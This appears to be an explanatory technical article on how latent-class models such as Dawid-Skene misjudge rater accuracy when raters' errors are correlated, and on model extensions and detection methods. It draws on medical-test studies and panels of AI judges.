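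sensitivity = p_1 + √[C_1 (1 − f) / f]

false-positive rate = p_1 − √[C_1 f / (1 − f)].

The frequency f is calculated from a three-way association between the votes. Let V be the average of (vote_1 − p_1)(vote_2 − p_2)(vote_3 − p_3), divided by √(c_12 × c_13 × c_23). Then f = 1/2 ± √[1/4 − 1/(4 + V²)], with f below one half when V is positive. Pepe and Janes say they have no intuitive explanation for why f depends only on V.

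The votes on the 1,000 items above in fact come from three raters who each have 80% sensitivity and specificity. Half of the items are truly positive. Rater 3 errs independently. Raters 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.04 between their votes within each true class, so both are wrong on 8% of items instead of the 4% expected if they erred independently, and their phi is 0.04 / 0.16, or 0.25.

If all the errors were independent, every pair's votes would have a covariance of 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The shared errors raise c_12 to 0.13 and leave c_13 and c_23 at 0.09. The votes are symmetric, so V is 0 and f is one half. The formula gives

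- raters 1 and 2: 0.5 + √(0.13 × 0.09 / 0.09) = 86.1%
- rater 3: 0.5 + √(0.09 × 0.09 / 0.13) = 75.0%.

These are the values that EM reached. The inflated covariance is in the numerator for raters 1 and 2 and in the denominator for rater 3, so the model overrates the dependent pair and underrates the one independent rater. The distortion grows with the correlation, although all three raters are always right 80% of the time:

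| Phi between raters 1 and 2 | Estimated accuracy of raters 1 and 2 | Estimated accuracy of rater 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 68% |

In the last row, raters 1 and 2 always give the same label. The model treats that label as the truth, so the 68% it reports for rater 3 is how often rater 3 agrees with them.

The model also overestimates how likely its labels are to be right. With a phi of 0.25, it gives the majority a 93% chance of being right when only rater 3 disagrees, but the true figure is 68%. Over all items, it estimates that the majority is right 92.0% of the time, but the true figure is 87.2%. Even three independent raters of this quality would achieve only 89.6%.

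If all three pairs had the extra covariance of 0.04, every estimate would be 86.1%. The model would then rank the raters correctly as equals, and the error would be harder to notice.

The published version of Pepe and Janes's *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. This is a fair criticism of using the estimates to measure accuracy, but as the example shows, the direction of their error can be predictable.

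### When the estimated error rates are too low

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives a more general result about that direction and credits it to a 1988 paper by John Uebersax. The result starts from the fact that the model's class is whatever two-way split of the items best explains the votes, which need not be the true class. For example, if raters of online comments all react to swear words, the model may separate comments with swear words from those without, instead of abusive comments from harmless ones.

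The result says that a rater's true false-positive rate and true miss rate are both at least as high as the model's estimates, if two conditions hold:

1. By the model's own estimates, the rater's false-positive rate and miss rate add up to no more than 100%, so the rater does no worse than chance.
2. Once an item's model class is known, its true class says nothing more about how raters will vote.

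To prove this, suppose the model estimates a rater's false-positive rate and miss rate at 10% each, but its positive class contains 20% of the truly negative items. By the second condition, the rater votes positive on 90% of those items, as on any others in that class. On the remaining 80% of true negatives, the rater votes positive 10% of the time. The true false-positive rate is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. Putting any true negatives in the positive class raises the rate above 10%, because the rater votes positive more often in that class. The same argument works for misses.

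An analyst can check the first condition from the fitted model but can't confirm the second from the votes, because it involves the unknown truth. The second condition is plausible when all the raters respond to the same misleading feature, since the truth then affects their votes only through that feature. It is less plausible when one rater has information that the others lack. It must fail in the three-rater example, because the model gives rater 3 an error rate of 25% when the true rate is 20%, and the result would rule this out if the condition held.

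In *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, Uebersax (1989) describes accuracies inferred from agreement as either direct estimates or upper bounds, depending on how the raters work. If even the upper bound is too low for the purpose, the analyst can reject the rater without any gold labels.

The result applies to error rates, not the number of errors. Spencer points out that the model may also misestimate how common positives are, so its estimate of the total number of false positives could be too low or too high.

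### Two checks against known truth

Spencer compares the model's estimates with known answers in two datasets. In the first, from Pepe and Janes, 666 subjects took three hearing tests, and a gold-standard measurement showed who had impaired hearing. The second is from *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?* (2008), for which Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. University records gave the true answers. The researchers deliberately made the second question vague.

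| | False positives: true | Model | Misses: true | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 40.1% | 12.9% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 36.0% | 13.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 53.7% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| Grades, question 1 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Grades, vague question | 1.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| Grades, question 3 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 25.0% | 1.2% |

The model's estimate is too low in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the other, the difference is 0.3 percentage points, which Spencer says could be due to chance.

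The hearing tests were poor, and their errors were strongly related. In Pepe and Janes's counts, phi is between 0.31 and 0.47 for every pair of tests, both among people with impaired hearing and among those without. In the model, that agreement can only come from accurate tests. For the 207 subjects who were positive on all three tests, the model puts the chance of impairment at 99.2%, but only 63.3% were impaired. For the 162 who were negative on all three, it puts the chance at 0.9%, but 23.5% were impaired.

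The model and the gold standard can be expected to disagree on about 38% of the subjects. If the model is right, the gold standard must be wrong for those subjects. We can't tell from the data whether the gold standard is wrong without outside knowledge of its quality.

The likely cause of the shared errors is easier to see in the grades data. Each graduate answered all three questions, and anyone who wanted to hide a bad grade had a reason to do so each time. According to the records, 60% of the graduates had received such a grade. About a quarter of them denied it on questions 1 and 3, leaving 45% of all graduates who admitted it. The model's error rates match the observed answers only if its positive class also contains about 45% of graduates. (Kreuter and colleagues report 55%, which may be the size of the other class.) The positive class therefore seems to consist of graduates who would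 admit to a bad grade, and questions 1 and 3 have almost no errors when measured against that class.

Even so, the model correctly identified the vague question as the worst. Kreuter and colleagues conclude that the model is useful for spotting flawed questions but that its error rates "cannot be taken literally". In the hearing data, it also ranked the tests correctly by their misses. Rankings can stay correct when all the raters share errors to a similar degree, as these tests did, but they are much less reliable when only some raters share errors, as in the three-rater example.

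Kreuter and colleagues also tried the model with only two questions at a time. Two yes-or-no questions give three frequencies, too few to estimate the model's five unknowns without extra assumptions. Analysts usually assume that two groups of people differ in how common the condition is but have the same error rates. The model's estimates still identified the vague question when the researchers grouped the graduates by gender, which roughly met both assumptions. But when they grouped them by whether they had answered by telephone or online, which met neither, the estimates made the vague question look better than the other two.

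### Does the model at least give better labels?

A model with biased estimates of raters' error rates could still combine votes well, since the label depends only on which class has the higher probability. The Dawid-Skene model does best when raters differ a lot in quality or make different kinds of mistakes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, who missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three votes per item, the model labeled 88.1% of items correctly, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. Without the adversarial annotators, the model's advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

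The Dawid-Skene model had much less information to use from Kohli's panel of AI judges, because the nine judges were about equally accurate and their errors were strongly correlated. Kohli compared the model with a majority vote on the three tasks described earlier and on a fourth, in which the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best single judge |
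|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence pairs | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Second sentence pairs | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Two hypotheses | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Two chatbot answers | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The model labeled 13 fewer items in 1,000 correctly than the majority vote on the first task, and 8 more on the third. These differences are small, so they suggest that the model didn't help, not that it generally does harm. Kohli attributes the loss on the first task to correlation between the judges, which can make EM misestimate their error rates. But better estimates of accuracy wouldn't have helped much. When Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy against gold labels, the panel reached only 72.2% on that task, far short of the prediction for independent judges.

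The harm can be much larger when a few raters are nearly identical. Suppose two raters are copies of each other and right 70% of the time, while three others err independently and are right 80% of the time. A majority vote of the five is right on 84.8% of items. If EM starts from that vote, it ends up estimating the copies' accuracy at 100% and that of the three better raters at 62%. Its labels then match the copies' votes, which are right only 70% of the time. This happens because the copies never disagree, and the model can fit perfect agreement only by giving both raters perfect accuracy.

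The model can also treat a reasonable minority opinion as rater error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two collections of safety ratings in which people legitimately disagreed. The model attributed dissent on the less common class to rater error and concentrated its probabilities on "unsafe".

### Looking for the correlation in the output

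The fitted model has no parameter for dependence between raters' errors. In the three-rater example, the obvious ways to recover the correlation from the model's other results all fail.

Multiplying the estimated error rates of raters 1 and 2 gives a joint error rate of 1.9% (0.139 × 0.139), but the true rate is 8%. The model treats the panel as three independent raters, although the true effective number is about 2.6.

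Using the model's labels as gold labels is worse. In this example they match the majority vote, and two of the three raters can't both be in the minority. Raters 1 and 2 therefore never appear to be wrong together, and their phi is −0.14 instead of 0.25. If the analyst weights each possible label by its probability under the model instead, phi is exactly 0, because fitting the model sets those probabilities so that the errors are independent.

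The standard Dawid-Skene model can't measure how dependent raters' errors are, because it assumes they are independent within each class. With three raters, the votes can't reveal that this assumption is wrong, because the model reproduces the frequency of every voting pattern exactly. Labelling more items only narrows the confidence intervals around the wrong accuracies. With four or more raters, shared errors can show up as a poor fit, and some models add terms for dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* notes that work on AI judges has mostly combined votes without such terms.

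## How can a latent-class model include correlated raters?

Statisticians have extended the Dawid-Skene model in four main ways, each adding parameters for how raters depend on one another given an item's true class. Most of this work comes from medicine, where the raters are diagnostic tests and the items are patients.

An analyst might use such a model to get better combined labels, or better estimates of each rater's accuracy, by no longer counting related votes as separate evidence. An analyst might also use it to estimate how strong the dependence is. A model can produce good labels and accuracy estimates but still estimate the dependence badly.

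### Covariances between pairs

The most direct extension adds a covariance for each pair of raters in each true class. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, trace this approach to a 1985 paper by Vacek and its Bayesian version to Dendukuri and Joseph in 2001. With votes again coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the formula for truly positive items is

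P(raters 1 and 2 vote v_1 and v_2) = P(v_1) × P(v_2) + (−1)^(v_1 + v_2) × c.

The covariance c raises the probability that the two raters agree. Truly negative items have their own covariance. Since c is the numerator of the phi formula, the analyst can convert it to phi within the class.

Take the earlier example in which all raters are right 80% of the time, half of the items are positive, and raters 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.04 within each class. The Dawid-Skene model put those two at 86% and the independent rater 3 at 75%. Now add a fourth rater, also 80% accurate and independent, and let the model include a covariance for raters 1 and 2. It can then estimate rater 1's accuracy without using rater 2 at all:

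0.5 + √(c_13 × c_14 / c_34) = 0.5 + √(0.09 × 0.09 / 0.09) = 80%.

The accuracies account for all but 0.04 of the covariance between raters 1 and 2, and the model treats the rest as the result of shared errors. The estimates of both the accuracies and the dependence are correct, but only because the analyst knew which pair to connect. A model that connected raters 3 and 4 instead would fit these votes equally well but give incorrect accuracies of 86% and 75%.

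Analysts often fit these models by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of parameter values, favouring those that agree with the votes and the analyst's prior assumptions. Covariances complicate this because some values would imply negative probabilities. For two raters with 80% accuracy, their covariance c must lie between −0.04 and 0.16. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that simple formulas for such limits are rarely available for more than two tests. Programs can discard impossible draws, but this may change the analyst's intended prior.

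### A random effect for each item

In 1996 Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed giving each item a hidden number that moves all the raters together. Among truly positive items,

P(rater j votes positive on item i) = Φ(a_j + b_j × s_i),

where s_i comes from a standard normal distribution and Φ is the normal curve's cumulative probability, which turns any number into a probability. A high s_i marks a positive item that is easy to recognise, such as a patient with severe disease. The parameter b_j measures how strongly rater j responds to it. If every b is zero, the raters are conditionally independent. Truly negative items have their own a and b values.

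This is Eckhardt and Lee's argument about varying difficulty, applied within each class. Difficulty has to vary widely to produce much correlation. Keddie and colleagues, who use a logistic curve instead of Φ, simulate tests with a median sensitivity of 65% and a b of 1. The middle half of patients then have sensitivities between 48% and 78%, yet phi between two such tests is only about 0.17.

We can also think of each rater as giving the item a hidden score and voting positive when it is above zero. The scores of raters j and k then have the correlation

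b_j b_k / √[(1 + b_j²)(1 + b_k²)].

With five raters, five b values therefore determine all ten correlations in a class. This saves parameters but rules out some plausible patterns. If raters 1 and 2 share one bias while raters 3 and 4 share another, all four must have nonzero b values, and the formula then also makes rater 1 correlated with rater 3. Using several random effects can avoid this, but it adds parameters and slows fitting.

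The latent-class multivariate probit model removes the restriction by giving every pair of hidden scores its own correlation. With five raters, that means ten correlations per class.

### Hidden subtypes

Enhanced Bayesian classifier combination, a 2019 model by Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, divides each true class into hidden subtypes. Abusive comments might include open insults and sarcastic ones. Raters are independent within a subtype, but their error rates differ from one subtype to another. For a true class with subtypes s, each making up a share w_s of the class,

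P(v_1, …, v_m | class) = Σ_s w_s × t_1(s, v_1) × … × t_m(s, v_m).

The dependence between raters comes from differences between the subtypes' error tables. Suppose 80% of positives are ordinary and 20% are tricky, and raters 1 and 2 each recognise 90% of the ordinary ones but only 40% of the tricky ones. Each has an overall sensitivity of 80%, and their covariance within the class is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4)², or 0.04, as in the earlier example. Rater 3, who recognises 80% of both kinds, is uncorrelated with them within the class. The model can therefore represent a group of raters who share a blind spot that the others lack.

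EM works much as before, except that the E-step spreads each item's probability over subtypes instead of classes. But the votes alone don't show which class a subtype belongs to. For example, raters 1 and 2 usually vote negative on the tricky positives, while rater 3 usually votes positive. The votes would look the same if these items were truly negative and rater 3 usually misjudged them. The model therefore needs a prior assumption that raters tend to be right within every subtype, which is doubtful for the items on which most raters share an error.

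### Couplings between votes

An Ising model, which originated in the physics of magnets, links the votes directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* applies it to AI judges. For true class y,

P(v_1, …, v_m | y) = exp(Σ_j h_j v_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk v_j v_k) / Z,

where h and W can differ between the classes and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coupling W_jk is a log odds ratio. If rater k votes positive instead of negative while all other votes stay the same, the odds that rater j votes positive are multiplied by exp(W_jk). The latent-class log-linear model that Okkaoglu and colleagues studied in medicine has the same form.

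Any values of h and W give valid probabilities, so this model doesn't need limits like those on covariances. But h no longer gives a rater's sensitivity or specificity directly. To find them, the analyst has to add up the probabilities of all the vote patterns in which that rater votes positive.

Z is a sum over every possible pattern of votes, so its number of terms doubles with each extra rater. The Ising paper avoids computing Z by using a pseudo-likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of each rater's vote given the other raters' votes on the same item. The paper fits the model with EM. For each class, the M-step fits a logistic regression of each rater's votes on the other raters' votes, weighting every item by its current probability of belonging to that class.

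The four models describe the same dependence with very different numbers. This is how each of them would express the shared errors of raters 1 and 2, who have 80% accuracy and a phi of 0.25:

| Model | What the analyst would see |
|---|---|
| Covariance | c = 0.04 |
| Random effect | b = 0.88 for both raters, which gives their hidden scores a correlation of 0.44 |
| Subtypes | For example, 90% accuracy on four fifths of the class and 40% on the rest |
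| Ising | W = 1.33 |

An analyst who wants to compare panels should therefore convert the fitted model's output into phi or a joint error rate.

### Why couplings can make the best rule quadratic

To choose a label, the analyst compares the probability of the observed votes under the two classes. In an Ising model, the log-odds that the item is positive are

constant + Σ_j (h_j,pos − h_j,neg) v_j + Σ_{j<k} (W_jk,pos − W_jk,neg) v_j v_k.

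If the couplings are the same in both classes, the last sum is zero and the best rule is a weighted vote, though the couplings still affect the weights. For two independent raters who are each 80% accurate, changing one rater's vote from negative to positive multiplies the odds of a positive label by 16. If the raters have a covariance of 0.04 in both classes, the same change multiplies the odds by only 8.5, because the two votes partly repeat each other.

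If the couplings differ between classes, the products of votes stay in the formula, which makes it quadratic. For example, if the two raters share errors only on truly negative items, the first positive vote multiplies the odds by 22.7 and the second by 6. No fixed weights can reproduce this, because the effect of one rater's vote on the odds depends on how the other voted.

In the extreme case, individual votes carry no information and only the agreement between them matters. The Ising paper proves a theorem about judges who each vote positive half the time whatever the truth, but whose votes are strongly correlated on positive items and only weakly correlated on negative ones. A rule that assumes independence can't use these votes to tell positive items from negative ones, but a rule based on how lopsided the vote is, in either direction, makes almost no errors once the panel is large enough.

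A second theorem covers judges who are each better than chance. On some positive items, most of them give the wrong answer together, and the independent rule treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence for a negative label. For one of the paper's simulated settings, its formula gives the independent rule an error rate of about 8% however many judges vote, while the best rule's error rate falls towards zero with more judges. These proofs concern ideal rules with known parameters, so they don't show that an analyst could estimate the parameters well enough from real votes to use such a rule.

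### Three tests with AI judges

The Ising paper also tested the method on real votes from six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. These judges decided whether a Wikipedia passage answered a question (about 3,000 items), whether an online comment was toxic (4,000) and whether a summary of a news article was good (1,100). The researchers fitted each statistical model to the unlabelled votes and compared its labels with the gold labels. The results are averages over 20 trials.

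| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings in both classes | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The model with separate couplings correctly labelled 7 to 8 more items per 100 than the weighted vote did. That is a large gain, especially since Kohli found almost no benefit from the Dawid-Skene model on another panel of AI judges.

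The models may help less in practice. The researchers tuned the models' settings by hand for best performance. If they judged performance by the gold labels, an analyst without gold labels couldn't do the same. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which beat the majority vote on three of Kohli's four tasks.

In the summary task, the bad summaries contained factual errors, but all six judges were asked whether the summary was comprehensive, concise, coherent and independent, with no mention of factual accuracy. This omission may help explain why a simple majority did little better than chance on a dataset that was about half good and half bad. Some of the dependence between the judges probably came from the shared prompt.

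These tests evaluated only the combined labels. The researchers had gold labels and could have calculated how correlated the judges' errors were, but they did not compare the fitted couplings with that correlation. The results are therefore good evidence that modelling dependence can improve labels, but they do not show whether the couplings measure the dependence correctly.

### More unknowns than the votes can determine

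Four raters who answer a yes-or-no question can produce 16 patterns of votes. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so only 15 are free to vary. The independent model has nine parameters: the share of positive items, four sensitivities and four specificities. Adding a covariance or coupling for each of the six pairs of raters in both classes takes 12 more. The model then has 21 parameters, six more than the votes can determine.

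| Raters | Free frequencies | Parameters if independent | With all pairwise terms in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |
| 9 | 511 | 19 | 91 |

Five or more raters give enough frequencies, but this is only a minimum requirement, because different parameter values may still produce nearly the same frequencies. With nine raters, many of the 512 possible rating patterns will also be rare or absent in a sample of 1,000 items.

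One way to close the gap is to allow only a few pairs to be correlated. For visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, researchers had results from two antibody tests, an antigen test and a direct search for the parasite. They assumed that, in infected patients only, the antibody tests depended on each other because both respond to the amount of antibody in the blood, and the antigen test and parasite search depended on each other because both respond to the number of parasites. Their model needs two extra parameters instead of 12. Such assumptions are harder to make about AI judges, since the most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies.

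Another option is to set several terms equal. With four raters, using the same couplings in both classes adds six parameters instead of 12, for a total of exactly 15. A random-effect model with a separate b for each rater and class has 17 parameters, which is still too many. Using one common b per class reduces this to 11.

Bayesian analysts can instead keep all the terms and add priors. A shrinkage prior pulls each coupling towards zero unless the votes give strong evidence for it. Priors on accuracy also help, such as one that assumes a well-studied test almost never gives a false alarm. But where the votes can't determine a parameter, the estimate mostly reflects the prior.

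A prior that looks neutral can contain a strong assumption. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) examines a supposedly vague prior for b in the random-effect model, with every value between 0 and 5 equally likely. This prior implies a typical correlation of 0.78 between two tests' hidden scores before the analyst has seen any data.

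### How well do the models estimate accuracy?

Simulations can test these models because the researcher who generates the data knows every true value. Three recent studies did this for medical tests.

| | Keddie and colleagues | Cerullo and colleagues | Okkaoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| People per dataset | 500 | 300 or 3,000 | 500, 2,000 or 5,000 |
| Share with the disease | 50% | 20% | 23% to 54% |
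| Dependence in the fitted models | Random effect | Random effect, or a correlation for every pair | Couplings |

Keddie and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets for each of four patterns of dependence among five tests. The first test had a specificity of 99% and was independent of the other four, which could share errors. When those four were dependent among people with the disease, the model that assumed independence did worst on the first test. The model's 95% interval for that test's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of datasets, compared with 97% when the model included a random effect for people with the disease. As in the three-rater example, the model that assumed independence underestimated the accuracy of the independent test.

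Including this random effect when the tests were independent reduced efficiency by less than 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain whether any exists. Their most general model, with random effects in both classes, produced convergence warnings in 3% to 13% of datasets, and they excluded those datasets. The simulation also favored the random-effect models, because all four dependent tests had the same b in both the data and the models.

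Cerullo and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They compared the random-effect model with the multivariate probit model, which has a separate correlation for every pair. The table shows the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points, for datasets of 3,000 people. The ranges come from different priors.

| True dependence | Independent model | Random effect | Separate correlations |
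|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.3–3.8 | 3.7–5.3 |
| Random-effect pattern, sensitivities of 55–70% | 12.4 | 5.6–7.2 | 5.9–6.8 |
| Random-effect pattern, sensitivities of 86–93% | 5.8 | 4.3–6.0 | 3.3–5.0 |
| Uneven pattern, sensitivities of 55–70% | 9.3 | 13.3–13.7 | 4.2–6.1 |
| Uneven pattern, sensitivities of 86–93% | 5.6 | 10.3–14.5 | 3.5–5.2 |

In the uneven pattern, some pairs of tests had hidden scores with a correlation of 0.10 and others as much as 0.65. A single random effect can't represent this, and it gave worse estimates than ignoring the dependence. For the tests with lower sensitivities, more data didn't correct for the wrong structure, and the error was larger with 3,000 people than with 300.

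Separate correlations were the safer choice whenever the tests were dependent, but this was partly because the priors for the first test's sensitivity and specificity were centred on or near the true values. An analyst of a new labelling task will rarely know one rater's accuracy so well.

Okkaoglu and colleagues generated 1,250 datasets in each of 36 scenarios, with dependence patterns based mostly on real studies of HIV, leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis. When they specified the dependent pairs in the coupling model, it was generally much less biased than the independent model, even if the data came from a covariance or random-effect model. But the correct model could still give biased estimates in a moderately large sample. In the tuberculosis setting with 2,000 children, it overestimated the sensitivities of two tests by about 7 percentage points on average. The bias was much smaller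 with 5,000 children.

Fitting time may matter to an analyst who wants to try several models. On one dataset of 2,000 people, the coupling model took 1.3 seconds to fit, the covariance model 4.1 seconds and the random-effect model 51 minutes. Cerullo and colleagues wrote faster software for the random-effect and multivariate probit models, and their study would not have been practical without it.

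### How well do they estimate the dependence?

The estimates of dependence were much less reliable than the estimates of accuracy. The clearest example in Cerullo and colleagues involves tests with high sensitivities and a random-effect pattern of dependence. Among people with the disease, the true correlations between hidden scores averaged 0.38. With 3,000 people and a common prior centred on zero, the multivariate probit model's estimates averaged only about 0.16, but its typical error for a test's sensitivity was 3.9 percentage points.

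With 300 people, the same model estimated the average correlation at about 0.11. One version of the random-effect model got the average almost exactly right but estimated the sensitivities less accurately, with a typical error of 6.6 percentage points compared with 5.1.

Cerullo and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect. When nearly every sick person tests positive on every test, the sensitivities must be high whatever the correlations are. Estimates of the correlations depend on the few sick people whom two tests both miss. In a sample of 300, about 60 people have the disease, and if two independent tests each miss 10% of them, both tests will miss fewer than one person on average. Joint errors are just as scarce when gold labels are available, but in a latent-class model the analyst also doesn't know which people are sick.

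Priors can also make independent tests look correlated. When the tests were independent and the prior allowed only positive correlations, the multivariate probit model estimated an average correlation of up to 0.29 with 300 people and 0.12 with 3,000. A prior that looks reasonable can therefore lead the model to underestimate a real correlation by more than half, or to estimate a substantial one when raters are independent.

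Okkaoglu and colleagues looked at a simpler question, whether the model can at least find out which raters depend on each other. They included couplings for all pairs, used shrinkage priors, and counted a dependence as found when the 95% interval for its coupling excluded zero. These are the results for 2,000 people, with ranges across three shrinkage priors:

| True dependence | Real dependences found | False ones reported |
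|---|---|---|
| One pair out of four tests, one class | 100% | 13–17% |
| Two separate pairs out of four tests, one class | 52–56% | 1–2% |
| All pairs among four of five tests, one class | 46–54% | 2–4% |
| All pairs among four of five tests, both classes | 13–15% | about 1% |

The last row is closest to a panel of AI judges, whose errors in Kohli's data were correlated in every true class. In that row, the method missed about six in seven real dependences, so an interval that includes zero is very weak evidence that two raters are independent. With narrower 60% intervals, the method found about half of the real dependences, but it also wrongly detected 17% to 25% of the couplings that should have been zero.

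These conditions were favourable because the researchers fitted the same kind of model that had generated the data. For the first three rows, they also restricted dependence to people with the disease, after finding that couplings in both classes were generally too hard to fit. In the last row, they allowed dependence in both classes. With five tests, that model has 31 parameters for 31 free frequencies, and in the largest samples 41% to 57% of the fits failed to converge.

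The fits that converged in that setting matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly, but their accuracy estimates were still clearly biased, though less than the independent model's. Okkaoglu and colleagues point out that missing or superfluous couplings may matter little to someone who only wants to know how accurate the tests are. Someone who wants to know whether raters share errors, however, is trying to estimate the couplings themselves.

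## Can groups of dependent raters be found from votes alone?

A model that includes dependence works best when the analyst already knows which raters share errors. Otherwise, the analyst can first look for groups of such raters with methods that compare how strongly different pairs of raters' votes correlate. The analyst can then build a model that accounts for the groups, or pick raters from different ones.

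### A test with four raters

The three-rater solution used the fact that the votes of two conditionally independent raters have a covariance of f(1 − f) × J_1 × J_2, where f is the frequency of positives and J reflects a rater's accuracy. Each covariance is therefore a product of two numbers, v_1 × v_2, with one number per rater. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, use this fact to rank raters by accuracy without gold labels. It also gives a test of independence. For any four raters,

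c_12 × c_34 = c_13 × c_24 = c_14 × c_23,

because all three products equal v_1 × v_2 × v_3 × v_4.

In the earlier example, each rater is right 80% of the time. If four such raters are independent, every covariance is 0.09, so all three products are 0.0081. If raters 1 and 2 share errors as before, c_12 rises to 0.13 and the first product becomes 0.0117, while the other two stay at 0.0081. The three products are then no longer equal, which the analyst can see without any gold labels.

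The test needs a reasonable number of items. With 1,000 items, the difference between the first two products has a standard error of about 0.0011, so a gap of 0.0036 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 items, the standard error is about 0.0025, and the same gap could plausibly be due to chance.

*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) checks the same thing by solving the three-rater model separately for each of the four trios. In the example, rater 1 appears to be 86% accurate in a trio with rater 2 but 80% accurate in the trio without rater 2. If all four raters were independent, every trio would give the same accuracy for a given rater. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) uses a related algebraic check to reject trios that seem too correlated, and acknowledges that the check misses some correlated trios.

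A failed equality doesn't show which pair is dependent, because the product c_12 × c_34 is too large whether raters 1 and 2 share errors or raters 3 and 4 do. A fifth rater, independent of the others, helps distinguish the two cases. If only raters 1 and 2 share errors, every group of four that contains both fails the test and every other group passes, which would not happen if only raters 3 and 4 shared errors.

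But in a second possible explanation, raters 1 and 2 are independent and 86% accurate, while raters 3, 4 and 5 are only 75% accurate and all share errors, with a phi of about 0.15. Both explanations predict exactly the same votes. The second needs three dependent pairs rather than one, so an analyst who expects dependence to be rare will choose the first, but that expectation has to come from something other than the votes.

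### Hidden sources

Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, built a method for large panels from the covariance pattern. In their model, each rater follows one hidden source, such as a textbook or a set of training data. The sources are independent given the true label, and raters who share a source are independent given that source's answer. For example, if raters 1 and 2 each matched their shared source 86% of the time and the source was right 92% of the time, each rater would be 80% accurate and their covariance would be 0.13.

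The covariance of two raters from different groups is still a product of two rater-specific numbers. Within a group it is also such a product, but with a different set of numbers. Jaffe and colleagues therefore give each pair i and j a score that adds up the failures of the equality over all other raters k and l:

score_ij = Σ |c_ij × c_kl − c_il × c_kj|.

In the example with five raters, the score is 0.0216 for raters 1 and 2, and 0.0072 for each of the other nine pairs.

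The next step is spectral clustering, which treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and groups raters who are strongly linked. The algorithm tries every possible number of groups and keeps the division that best reproduces the observed covariances. No fast method is known for finding the best division directly. The analyst can then fit an ordinary independent model twice, first within each group to estimate its source's labels, and then across the sources to estimate the true labels.

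Jaffe and colleagues tested their grouping algorithm on a simulation of 20 raters labelling 10,000 items. One group of raters shared a source, and the other raters were independent. The algorithm recovered the correct grouping every time when the correlated group had up to six members, and failed completely when it had more than seven.

We can see why by counting the nonzero terms in a pair's score. If all 20 raters are equally accurate, these terms are all the same size, so the score is proportional to their number.

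| Size of the correlated group | Both raters in the group | One in, one out | Both outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 306 | 17 | 2 |
| 6 | 182 | 65 | 30 |
| 8 | 132 | 77 | 56 |
| 10 | 90 | 81 | 90 |

Two dependent raters among 20 stand out clearly. But when half of the panel shares a source, a pair inside that group has the same score as a pair of independent raters outside it. The paper's theoretical guarantee, which covers panels that divide into equal groups, also weakens when the groups are large. Its lower limit on the score of a dependent pair falls to zero when there are only three groups. The method is therefore weakest at finding large groups, which an organisation most needs to find because they do the most damage to a majority vote.

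### A check against true labels

Jaffe and colleagues tested the scores on real data from the DREAM challenge, an international competition to find cancer mutations in genome data. Laboratories submitted programs that decided whether each candidate was a mutation, and the organisers released the true labels for three datasets, each with over 100,000 items. On the first dataset, which had 124 programs, Jaffe's team computed each pair's score from the votes alone, then used the true labels to measure how strongly the pair's votes depended on each other within the true classes. Pairs with high scores were strongly dependent.

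This is good evidence that the method can find real groups when it has plenty of data, but few labelling projects have 124 raters who all label 100,000 items. The comparison mainly supports trusting high scores, and a pair with a low score may still share some errors.

Knowing the groups improved the combined labels too. The table gives the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

| Dataset | Best single program | Majority vote | Model assuming independence | Model with groups |
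|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Second | 1.8% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
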